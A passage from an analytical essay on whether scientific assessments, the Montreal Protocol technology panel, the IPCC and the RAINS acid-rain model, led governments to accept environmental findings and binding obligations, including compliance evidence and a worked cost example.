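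Parson argues that companies sent good people because they benefited from taking part. The 1987 treaty already required cuts, and everyone expected more. A refrigerator maker needed to find a replacement quickly, and in a working group its engineers could work on the problem with the best engineers from other companies, protected from antitrust law. They also learned which uses would be hard to convert and where there might be new products to sell. In this respect, the treaty contributed as much to the assessment as the assessment did to later versions of the treaty. The Rand and academy studies had given companies no such reason to help.

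The panel made many specific judgements about how far and how fast each use could change. These were often more optimistic than people had expected, and most proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Governments seldom disputed them and kept giving the panel more work. When governments did object, they called the panel too cautious about as often as too bold, which is modest evidence that they did not think it was biased in either direction.

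Panel members went back to their industries and showed other companies what was possible. Unlike atmospheric scientists studying the stratosphere, the panel changed what it was assessing, because its judgement that solvent users could make 90% cuts became more accurate as more of them learned how.

Industry experts might also have favored their employers' products. The organizers dealt with this mainly by putting people with opposing interests in the same group. Companies selling alternatives wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to buy them wanted a slower one. Promoters of one technique served with promoters of another, who knew enough to catch exaggerated claims. This resembles Milgrom and Roberts's result that opposed parties can bring out much of the evidence that each would prefer to hide.

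The arrangement worked only under certain conditions. Parson found that when participants thought they could block further controls, companies did not take part seriously and the reports were technically weak. People also stopped sharing what they knew when a judgement might determine whether a particular firm succeeded or failed.

UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* also sets out formal rules for the panel. Governments nominate its members, who serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or employers. Each must disclose possible conflicts of interest every year, including jobs, shares, patents and the source of any funding for their work on the panel. A strong opinion alone is not a conflict. A member may keep some commercial information secret but must then stay out of all discussion of the subject. If consultation cannot resolve a dispute over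 a panel member, three quarters of the other members can exclude that person from an area of work. Observers may not attend meetings, and drafts stay confidential.

These rules took their present form in 2012, so they cannot explain why governments trusted the panel in 1990. Excluding the producers may have helped create that trust. The exclusion can hardly have seemed fair to the producers, yet DuPont had already committed to a phase-out and did not withdraw. Its commitment therefore did not depend on believing that every panel had treated it well.

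### Experts, arguments and money

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than thirty-five interviews, Peter Haas credits the acceptance of controls mainly to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials. They gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies, sometimes by persuading individuals and sometimes by gaining control of the channels through which decisions were made. Haas considers their influence on the United States and DuPont the most important, because it changed the situation for every other government and company. If so, many of the others may have responded more to American policy and a shrinking supply of CFCs than to the assessments.

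In *Ozone Discourses*, Litfin likewise emphasises a small group of experts who had no conventional political or economic power and who encouraged policymakers to think in terms of generations. But she doubts that knowledge has influence apart from power. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, she considers the epistemic-community account incomplete and examines how competing ways of presenting knowledge shaped the negotiations.

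The dispute of the mid-1980s fits this view fairly well. Respectable science supported both an estimate that 2 to 4% of the ozone layer would eventually disappear, which did not sound urgent, and an estimate that production must fall by 85% to stop chlorine from accumulating. Advocates of controls had an obvious reason to prefer asking how far production must fall.

Parson places the influence of the assessments after the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, describes how scientists resolved the main doubts about ozone loss in Antarctica and worldwide over the following year, and how calls for the complete elimination of CFCs spread. He considers the expert panels central to the regime's ability to adapt. His account fits the dates best, because the assessments are much more clearly connected to the phase-outs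 of 1990 and 1992 than to the 50% cut of 1987.

The rival explanation is that controls suited the companies. Grundmann doubts that a unified scientific voice drove the negotiations. He notes that five firms in four countries dominated CFC production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available for various uses. American producers, who had lost the spray-can market at home, also wanted an international rule that would remove their European rivals' advantage. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how leading chemical firms first opposed a binding regime, then supported it and competed to sell replacements.

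Commercial interest explains rather well why DuPont wanted everyone bound by the same rules. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, which stated the company's new policy, Joseph Glas called on all nations to ratify the Protocol quickly and start its assessment process at once. Commercial interest explains the timing of the new policy less well. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements by then, yet the company stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s. Customers would not pay several times as much for a new chemical while the old one was on sale. Substitutes would be profitable only if governments restricted CFCs, and governments had little reason to do that unless they believed CFCs were dangerous.

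The scientific and financial explanations are compatible. It is harder to show that governments needed an assessment as well as ordinary research. A few British scientists discovered the ozone hole through ordinary research, and that discovery alone might have caused enough alarm to start the negotiations. The best example in favour of the assessments is again 1988, because the Ozone Trends Panel reanalysed the data and found the decline in ozone in the north itself, rather than only summarising other people's papers.

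DuPont also failed to get much of what it wanted afterwards. Electronics companies switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for a DuPont solvent. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited the HCFCs that DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40% of demand. These measures would be hard to explain if the producers had controlled the process.

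### Why developing countries held out

Neither the science nor the new market was enough to persuade most developing countries to join. They objected to the idea of a shared problem that every country had to help solve, arguing that industrialised countries, which consumed more than 80% of CFCs, had caused the damage. Their own use was small but growing quickly as more people bought refrigerators. The substitutes would cost more, and at first only large chemical companies in rich countries would be able to make them. Joining would therefore mean paying to help fix a problem they blamed on industrialised countries, and buying the substitutes from those countries' companies.

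The complaint concerned the legitimacy of the regime, so adding more foreign authors to the scientific panel would not have resolved it. None of this depends on doubts about chlorine chemistry, and Maxwell and Briscoe mention no such doubts.

At the London meeting of 1990, rich countries agreed to a fund for developing countries and promised them easier access to technology, in addition to the longer deadlines they already had. Rich countries refused to make technology licensing compulsory. The new preamble in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* recognises the "developmental needs of developing countries". Producers could also exceed their limits by up to 15% of their 1986 output to supply those countries. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

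Developing countries' governments could read the 1988 and 1989 findings before the 1990 London meeting, but the two largest countries, China and India, joined the treaty only after they were offered money. Grundmann writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty, but this is hard to reconcile with how much other countries paid to bring them in. The technology panel now aims to draw about half its members from developing countries, which may well affect how those countries judge its later advice.

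### Compliance and the return of CFC-11

The ozone case best supports the last of the four links between a finding and a lasting change in conduct, the acceptance of tighter rules as the science changes. Developed countries accepted tighter rules at least twice within five years, each time after a specific, more serious finding. DuPont is the clearest example of accepting a finding and then an obligation based on it, though the phase-out it accepted in March 1988 was voluntary. The United States government moved in the same direction later that year. For developing countries, the evidence shows only that they accepted the findings.

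Compliance is the hardest result to credit to the assessments. Parson reports that the regime reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in fifteen years and that companies consistently stayed ahead of their legal limits. Downs and colleagues would answer that an obligation firms exceed without being forced is shallow. The technology panel may have helped make it shallow by helping companies find cheaper alternatives, which reduced what anyone could gain by cheating. If so, the panel contributed to compliance through technical help, whether or not companies thought the process was fair. The treaty's trade restrictions and its fund also gave governments reasons to comply.

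Some companies could still gain by breaking the rules. The treaty banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam, from 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The researchers noticed because the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas.

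In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate the increase in CFC-11 emissions. A task force of the technology panel concluded that leaks from old refrigerators and buildings were unlikely to account for all of it and that somebody had probably resumed production to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

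After others discovered the violation, the panels gave the parties a shared account of it that no single government had written. The fairness of that account probably mattered little to the foam makers, who used CFC-11 because it was cheap. It may have mattered more to the Chinese government, which had to decide whether to treat the accusation as science or as a foreign attack. But the threat of embarrassment could have led to the same inspections. Scientists never located the rest of the extra emissions, because large parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect them.

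## Did the IPCC make climate obligations easier to accept?

The IPCC has persuaded governments to accept findings about climate change far more often than obligations. Most governments, including some with a great deal to lose from the findings, treat its summaries as common ground in negotiations. But the treaties that followed its reports required much less than the findings implied, and the country that supplied the most authors for recent summaries is now leaving those treaties.

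### From outline to approved summary

Governments take part in almost every stage of preparing an IPCC report, under procedures that the panel adopted in 1999 and has amended several times since (IPCC, 2013).

1. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the elected scientists who steer the IPCC) nominate experts to a meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then agree on the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget.
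2. The same bodies nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them. It aims for a range of views, regions and experience, and each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.
3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review for at least six weeks.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft for at least eight weeks. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
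5. A smaller group of authors drafts the summary for policymakers, and governments comment on it in writing. Delegates then meet the authors for about five days and go through the summary line by line until they reach consensus.
6. The delegates accept the full report without going through it line by line.

The authors in the room limit how delegates can change the text. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter of Hannah Hughes's 2024 book on the IPCC, describes these authors as the judges of whether a proposed change still fits the underlying chapters. Even so, sentences can become vaguer or be removed.

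In IPCC usage, "approval" of a report's summary means that delegates have discussed and agreed on every line, and that the summary is consistent with the chapters. "Acceptance" of the full report means only that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. Neither obliges a government to cut emissions or sign anything, and a government that disagrees with a passage can ask the IPCC to record its view. Approval therefore commits a government to a finding at most, though it makes denying that finding later more awkward.

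### Who writes the reports

Developing countries distrusted the early IPCC process. When governments met in Sweden in 1990 to approve an overview of the first assessment, Brazil brought its own study to dispute the draft's treatment of tropical deforestation, and other developing countries refused to join a consensus. According to an account quoted by Hughes, the meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. That December, the UN General Assembly put the treaty negotiations under its own authority instead of leaving them with the IPCC and its parent organisations. Many developing countries had wanted this because they had few people in the IPCC.

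Frank Biermann's study of India, part of the Harvard-led project on assessments, helps explain the distrust. He interviewed Indian experts and attributed the weak influence of global assessments there partly to how few Indians had taken part and partly to the questions the assessments covered. Many Indian experts cared most about emissions per person and which countries had caused the existing build-up of gases, but the early reports concentrated on global totals and future trends.

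Indian scientists also had reason to doubt some of the numbers. American estimates had put methane emissions from India's rice fields at about 38 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists measured the fields in 1991 and found roughly 4 million. Leaving people out had probably made the science worse as well as less fair, as it had with the inshore cod catches off Newfoundland.

In response, the IPCC paid travel costs for authors from developing countries, gave each working group a co-chair from a developing country, and chose more authors from outside the rich world. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied 37% of authors for the fifth assessment (2013–14), 44% for the sixth (2021–22) and about half for the seventh, which is now being written.

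These totals overstate the change because authors differ in influence. In the physical-science volume of the fourth assessment (2007), 10 of the 22 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, came from the United States or Britain by Hughes's count. For the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries, with the United States supplying the most, at 14%.

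Reviewing IPCC reports also takes staff. In a 2009 IPCC survey, about 32% of the developing and former communist countries that replied had not done a government review of any product of the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Hughes thinks the true figure for developing countries is probably much higher, since only 19 of them replied. A delegation whose government has not reviewed a report can make general remarks but has trouble arguing about a particular number.

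It is hard to show that the reforms changed which governments accepted the findings. India is again the most useful case. Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian, chaired the IPCC from 2002 to 2015. Yet when the fourth assessment was found to have falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, India's environment minister said the country could not depend only on the IPCC and promoted a national network of climate scientists. India later joined the Paris Agreement, in 2016. By then it had many more climate scientists and cheaper solar power, and the treaty let it choose its own target, so better representation in the IPCC is only one possible reason for joining.

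### The first two reports and their treaties

In its 1990 report, the IPCC calculated that emissions of long-lived greenhouse gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to hold concentrations at their existing level. Two years later, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its objective, to stabilise concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, closely follows the science, but its obligations do not. Industrialised countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, because the United States would not accept a binding target.

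The report probably helped start the negotiations, and it gave negotiators a vocabulary, but it had little effect on how much the convention required of anyone. The US Senate approved the convention unanimously, perhaps partly because it required so little.

There is a stronger case that the second assessment influenced an obligation. In Madrid in November 1995, governments approved the statement that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on global climate. They had already agreed in April to negotiate new commitments, so the report cannot have prompted the talks. But at a conference in Geneva in July 1996, the United States endorsed the report and announced for the first time that it would support binding targets. Most other ministers there took a similar position.

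The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 then required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), opponents in the United States objected mainly that large developing countries such as China and India were exempt from the cuts. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty with such an exemption, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

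All 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets through the first period complied, although nine of them emitted more than their limits and used credits from elsewhere to cover the excess. Downs and colleagues would distrust this kind of record. Emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had collapsed with their economies before the treaty existed, and Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew before the period ended.

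### An attack on the procedure

Companies that would have to pay for the cuts attacked the way the second assessment was produced. Their lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, included oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations. Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist, had revised the chapter on human influence after the Madrid meeting. In 1996 the coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", alleging that he had removed passages about uncertainty after governments had accepted the text. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the Wall Street Journal.

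Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the rules required. The rules were less clear about when authors had to stop revising. This may have been a weakness, and the IPCC later fixed it. Under its current procedures, the only substantive changes authors may make after acceptance are those needed to match the summary, and they must list them in writing. Review editors now also work with each chapter's authors on the comments they receive.

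Industry had lost some of its access by then. In 1990, lobbyists for oil and coal companies could propose wording during the approval of the text. Hughes reports that at the approval of the second assessment, the chair asked observers to leave the speaking to governments. The companies could therefore have felt unfairly treated.

Unfairness probably wasn't what bothered them. In 1995 a Mobil scientist had written in a draft primer for the coalition that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established, while stressing that the size of the warming was uncertain. The scientist also found the main contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition left that part out of the version it circulated. A firm that accepts much of a finding in private and attacks the procedure in public is probably looking for a reason to resist the rule.

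The attack seems to have had little effect on governments, which endorsed the report in Geneva a few weeks after Seitz's article. Industry had more success when it argued that the treaty was unfair because it exempted developing countries. That complaint, like developing countries' objection to the ozone treaty, was about the regime, not the assessment.

Some firms changed their position. In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said there was an effective consensus on a discernible human influence, using almost the same words that governments had approved in Madrid. BP had left the coalition, and in 1998 it voluntarily pledged to cut its own emissions to 10% below the 1990 level by 2010. It reported reaching the target about eight years early. This is a rare case of a firm accepting an IPCC finding, taking on an obligation and then complying with it. But BP also said that the cuts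 had saved it money, so the pledge did not require much sacrifice.

### The 1.5°C report

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that observers have credited the fifth assessment with informing this goal. However, pressure from small island states was a major reason for the lower figure, and Hughes points out that scientists had shown little interest in a 1.5°C limit before Paris. Governments set the goal and then invited the IPCC to study it.

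Governments approved the summary of the resulting report in October 2018. According to the summary, global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The United States said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference works by consensus, so four governments could block the word. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

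The dispute shows that approving a summary commits a government to little. All four governments had been free to contest every line of the summary, and had let it pass. At the conference, they resisted a verb that might have implied a duty to act on the numbers, but did not dispute any particular number. This suggests that they saw a difference between letting a finding stand and accepting its implications.

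The findings did influence some laws. In the week after the report came out, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers to reconsider the country's target. After receiving their advice, Parliament replaced a legal duty to cut emissions by 80% by 2050 with a duty to reach net zero by the same year, in June 2019. In 2021 the same four countries took part in the Glasgow climate conference, which recognised that the 1.5°C limit required a 45% cut by 2030. The United States had a new president by then, which may explain part of the change.

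### Why the Paris Agreement is a weak test

Each party to the Paris Agreement must prepare and submit a pledge, replace it every five years, and pursue domestic measures to achieve it. No party is legally bound to reach its target. A committee follows up on compliance but cannot punish anyone. A government can therefore comply fully while pledging very little.

The drafters chose not to make the Paris Agreement stricter, partly for the sake of the United States. Carbon Brief explains that the Obama administration took the view that the agreement imposed no binding obligations that would require the Senate's consent. The United States would probably not have joined a stricter treaty.

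High compliance with the agreement would therefore be almost no evidence of whether governments were willing to bear costs because of IPCC findings. The UN's Emissions Gap Report for 2026 estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if countries carried out their pledges (Harlan, 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*). The estimate is 0.3°C higher than the previous year's, partly because the United States decided to abandon its pledge.

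A better test is whether governments raise their pledges when the findings change. In 2023 the Paris Agreement's first global stocktake, a review of collective progress held every five years, repeated the IPCC's figure that emissions must fall by 60% from 2019 levels by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Every party accepted that text, but the pledges that followed fell far short of the 60% cut.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

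Governments must agree on a report's schedule before they can approve its contents, and they have failed to agree on one for the seventh assessment since January 2024. Many rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes finished by late 2028, when the second global stocktake ends at the COP33 summit. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

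In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and narrowed the choice to four schedules. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | All three ready for COP33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
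| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and even on the fastest schedule, only the first volume would be ready by then. The disagreement is therefore about whether ministers at COP33 will have new findings on impacts and on cutting emissions. Under the three-part framework, a late report would be less salient, however credible it was.

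Both camps appeal to fairness. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports from inside the meetings, observed that each side cited the need to include more authors and officials from developing countries. The 2009 survey suggests that reviewing is a real burden. But the least developed countries and small islands have the fewest people to do it, and they want the faster schedule. This makes it harder to believe that capacity is the main concern of well-staffed governments such as China's and Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia and Russia also export oil and gas, so a stocktake without a new volume on cutting emissions would suit them.

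The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a decision on the schedule or the budget, the sixth failure in a row. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that the volumes could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. On 4 December, at a resumed online session, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). If Skea was right, the volumes will not be ready by the end of 2028, and the governments that wanted a slower schedule have got one by not agreeing on a schedule.

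### The United States withdraws

The United States has gone further than any of these governments. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered departments to withdraw from the IPCC, the climate convention and 64 other bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The country left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025), and its withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). It remains a party to the convention until then, though in 2025 it did not report its emissions, which the convention requires. It also sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026).

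Governments belong to the IPCC through their membership of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so they cannot formally leave it and can only stop taking part. Carbon Brief reports that the United States missed a plenary for the first time in March 2025, nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing that year. It had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. Even so, 55 of the current authors work at American institutions and joined through other channels.

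The withdrawal is some evidence against the idea that joint authorship makes governments accept obligations. American scientists have had more influence over the reports than those of any other country, and before 2025 American delegates could contest each line of every summary. A president who calls global warming a "con job" still rejected both the findings and the treaties. Authorship may have affected earlier administrations, which supported binding targets in 1996 and joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, but if so, its effect depended on who held office.

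### Does approval buy acceptance or weaken the findings?

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it turns a scientific text into one that governments share. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that negotiators under the climate convention usually do not question an approved summary. Approval also gives a say to governments whose countries have few authors. Hughes describes the approval session as the place where developing countries can challenge how scientists from rich countries have framed the problem.

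Critics reply that governments do not challenge the summary afterwards because they have already removed what they disliked. In Madrid, delegates chose "discernible" over the stronger "appreciable". In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary. In comments on the draft, China had asked for more attention to accumulated emissions per person, while comments in line with rich countries' positions had stressed the recent growth of emissions in the developing world. Either emphasis could have influenced which countries would have to cut most under the next treaty. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that approval of his part of the summary had gained political credibility at the expense of scientific integrity.

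Both sides seem to be right about different parts of the text. The statements about physical science have become stronger over five rounds of approval, from a "discernible" human influence in 1995 to an "unequivocal" one in 2021. Saudi Arabia accepted the 2021 statement despite its interest in selling oil. The passages that governments make vague or delete tend to be about responsibility, money and groups of countries, the subjects closest to an obligation. The chapters keep the deleted material, but few ministers read them. Using the same procedure for AI would probably produce a similar pattern.

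The seventh assessment is stuck because governments must reach consensus on its schedule and budget as well as on the summary. Line-by-line approval of the summary does not require consensus on the schedule or budget, so the charge that approval invites obstruction needs qualifying. The IPCC could let its Bureau set the dates and still have governments approve the text, but governments would have to agree to that change by consensus too.

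## What happens when legal limits are calculated from the scientists' work?

Climate negotiators can accept every number in an IPCC summary and still choose their own targets. A few other regimes have tried to narrow that choice by calculating legal limits from the scientists' work. If a government trusts the calculation and has agreed to follow it, accepting the science should nearly amount to accepting the obligation. European governments came close to this with sulphur emissions in 1994, and they kept to the limits. Fisheries ministers, however, have often set quotas above the scientists' figures. Members of the whaling commission accepted a formula for safe catches but have never used it.

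### The trouble with equal cuts

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets. It kills fish and strips nutrients from soil, often far from the source. In Europe the prevailing wind carries the pollution towards the north-east, and northern soils are more sensitive to acid than southern ones. The damage therefore often fell on countries other than those that would have to pay to cut emissions.

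The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which European and North American governments signed in 1979, contained no numerical limits. A 1985 protocol required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, explains that the Soviet Union joined only because it could choose to cut the amount crossing its borders, since westerly winds kept most of its pollution away from its neighbours. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not join the protocol.

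Compliance was high, and by 1993 the parties' emissions had fallen by about half. But some scholars attribute most of the fall to the decline of heavy industry and to energy policy changes unrelated to the protocol. The protocol required an equal cut from each party, regardless of where its pollution landed or what it cost to remove.

### Critical loads and the RAINS model

Negotiators for the next protocol at first planned another equal cut, this time of 60%. Scientists offered them an alternative based on critical loads. The treaty they signed, the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994), defines a critical load as the exposure below which, on present knowledge, a pollutant does no significant harm to specified sensitive parts of the environment. For sulphur, this is roughly the most acid a lake or forest can receive each year without lasting damage.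 Soils formed from limestone neutralise a lot of acid, while granite soils neutralise very little.

The negotiators turned critical loads into national limits with RAINS, a computer model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria began to develop in 1983. The model combines data on each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, where the wind carries the pollution, and how much of it the land there can tolerate. A user can enter a policy and see the projected damage decades later, or enter an environmental goal and find the cheapest way to reach it.

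During the Cold War, scientific organisations in both the East and the West funded IIASA, and its chemists, ecologists and economists came from many countries. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, argue that negotiators would have been suspicious of the same results from a purely Russian or Swedish team. Both men led work on IIASA's RAINS model, so they have reason to think well of it, but Byrne also reports that it had considerable credibility. Negotiators could compare it with two other models, and officials could learn to run it in a few hours.

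This process was very different from the IPCC's. Eckley (2001), in *Designing effective assessments*, notes that the acid rain work produced few formal reports and drew a less clear line between scientists and policymakers. A government could test its own proposals on the model instead of waiting to comment on a draft, but this helps only if it has people who understand the results. *European air pollution assessments*, which discusses the EU's later use of the same scientific work, says the work can stay credible, legitimate and relevant only if each country has a broad scientific base.

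### A worked example with two countries

Suppose that countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur a year. A has limestone soils, which acid from the sulphur does not harm. B has granite soils and lies downwind. 40% of A's emissions and 60% of B's own land in B, so B receives 100 units, but its critical load is 50. The two governments agree to close 60% of this 50-unit gap, which means reducing the sulphur that falls on B by 30 units, to 70.

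A has old power stations and can cut up to 60 units at €1 million each, after which each further unit costs €4 million. B has already made its cheap cuts and must pay €3 million per unit. For each unit of sulphur kept off B's soil, the cost is

cost per unit of emissions / share of emissions that lands in B

Keeping one unit off B costs 1/0.4 = €2.5 million with A's cheap cuts, 3/0.6 = €5 million with cuts in B, and 4/0.4 = €10 million with A's expensive cuts. The cheapest plan uses all of A's cheap cuts, which keep 24 units off B, and cuts 10 units in B to keep off the remaining 6.

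| | A's cut | B's cut | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30% | 30% | €30m | €90m | €120m |
| Cheapest plan | 60% | 10% | €60m | €30m | €90m |

Both plans protect B's lakes equally well, and the second costs a quarter less in total. Under the second plan, though, A pays twice as much as it would under equal cuts, to protect another country's lakes. B could compensate A and still save money, but the 1994 protocol created no fund for such payments.

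The example also shows why A needs to trust the model. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* describes the tables of sources and receptors that scientists use to estimate how much of one country's pollution lands in another. If A's own scientists found that only 15% of its emissions reached B, rather than 40%, B would receive 75 units and the gap would shrink to 25. Cuts in A would then cost €6.7 million for each unit kept out of B, so B should make all the cuts and A would owe nothing. If B alone had supplied the 40% figure, A would have good reason to doubt it.

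RAINS did a similar calculation for the whole of Europe, with many sources and a map of critical loads.

### How much of the calculation became law

In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, compared with 30% in 1990. According to Hordijk and Amann, this scenario, with minor changes, became the basis of the 1994 protocol and saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts of 60%.

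Byrne gives more weight to what governments removed. Because of cost, the targets left out the most sensitive 5% of the land in each square of the critical-load map. Governments then negotiated a weaker overall goal, also because of cost, and aimed to close 60% of the gap between actual pollution and critical loads.

The legal text also gives parties room to depart from the calculations. Parties must keep pollution within critical loads in the long term only "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs", and the annex that lists the critical loads is only a recommendation. The national ceilings are binding, but under Article 8 a party whose ceiling does not match its calculated share "shall make every effort to undertake revised obligations", so the drafters evidently expected some ceilings not to match. New calculations do not automatically tighten the ceilings. The parties must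 agree to any amendment by consensus, and it binds only those that accept it, unlike an adjustment under the ozone treaty.

The national limits still differed far more than they would have under any equal cut. The table shows selected figures from the annex to the *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* (1994), in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

| Country | Emissions in 1980 | Emissions in 1990 | Last ceiling | Change from 1980 | Change from 1990 |
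|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 5,803 | 990 (2005) | −87% | −83% |
| Britain | 4,898 | 3,780 | 980 (2010) | −80% | −74% |
| Sweden | 507 | 130 | 100 (2000) | −80% | −23% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 3,210 | 1,397 (2010) | −66% | −56% |
| Russia (European part) | 7,161 | 4,460 | 4,297 (2010) | −40% | −4% |
| Spain | 3,319 | 2,316 | 2,143 (2000) | −35% | −7% |
| Greece | 400 | 510 | 570 (2010) | +43% | +12% |

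The treaty lists percentage cuts from 1980 levels, but the last column is a better guide to how much governments still had to cut. Russia's 40% cut was almost complete four years before it signed. Greece accepted a limit above its existing emissions. Germany, Britain and Poland still had to make much larger cuts.

### Did countries keep to the ceilings?

Byrne reports that all 29 parties met their targets under the 1994 protocol. Byrne's source is a 2006 review, which predates the 2010 ceilings and which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (2006) explicitly distinguished from an assessment of compliance. Later evidence is consistent with Byrne's report, however. A further protocol, signed at Gothenburg in 1999, set new ceilings for 2010, and every party had met its sulphur target by 2011.

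It is harder to show that the 1994 protocol caused the cuts. The working paper *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) compared emissions from 1960 to 2002 across 30 European countries, some of which had joined the sulphur protocols and some of which had not. It estimated that joining the 1994 protocol lowered emissions by about 4% a year, which would leave them roughly a quarter lower after eight years. To check whether chance could easily produce such a result, Aakvik and Tjøtta repeated the analysis with a thousand imaginary protocols assigned at random.

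Their method assumes that the countries that joined would otherwise have followed the same trend as those that did not. This is doubtful if governments joined because they already planned to cut emissions. For the 1985 protocol, Aakvik and Tjøtta found an effect of about 3% a year, whereas Ringquist and Kostadinova found no significant effect in 2005.

The commitment may also have been shallow. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, compared the 1994 targets with what each country would have done considering only its own costs and benefits. They concluded that the protocol was not a major advance. EU law is another possible cause, since a 1988 directive had already set reduction targets for existing power stations and other large plants. EU members that missed those targets faced legal action whatever they thought of RAINS.

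Nitrogen is a more useful comparison. Negotiators also used RAINS for the Gothenburg protocol, and based its ceilings for several pollutants on critical loads. Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Spain all exceeded their 2010 limits for nitrogen oxides, Luxembourg by 100%. Six countries exceeded their ammonia limits in 2011. These were mostly the same governments, working with the same institute under the same convention, so distrust of the process is unlikely to explain why they kept one set of limits and broke the other.

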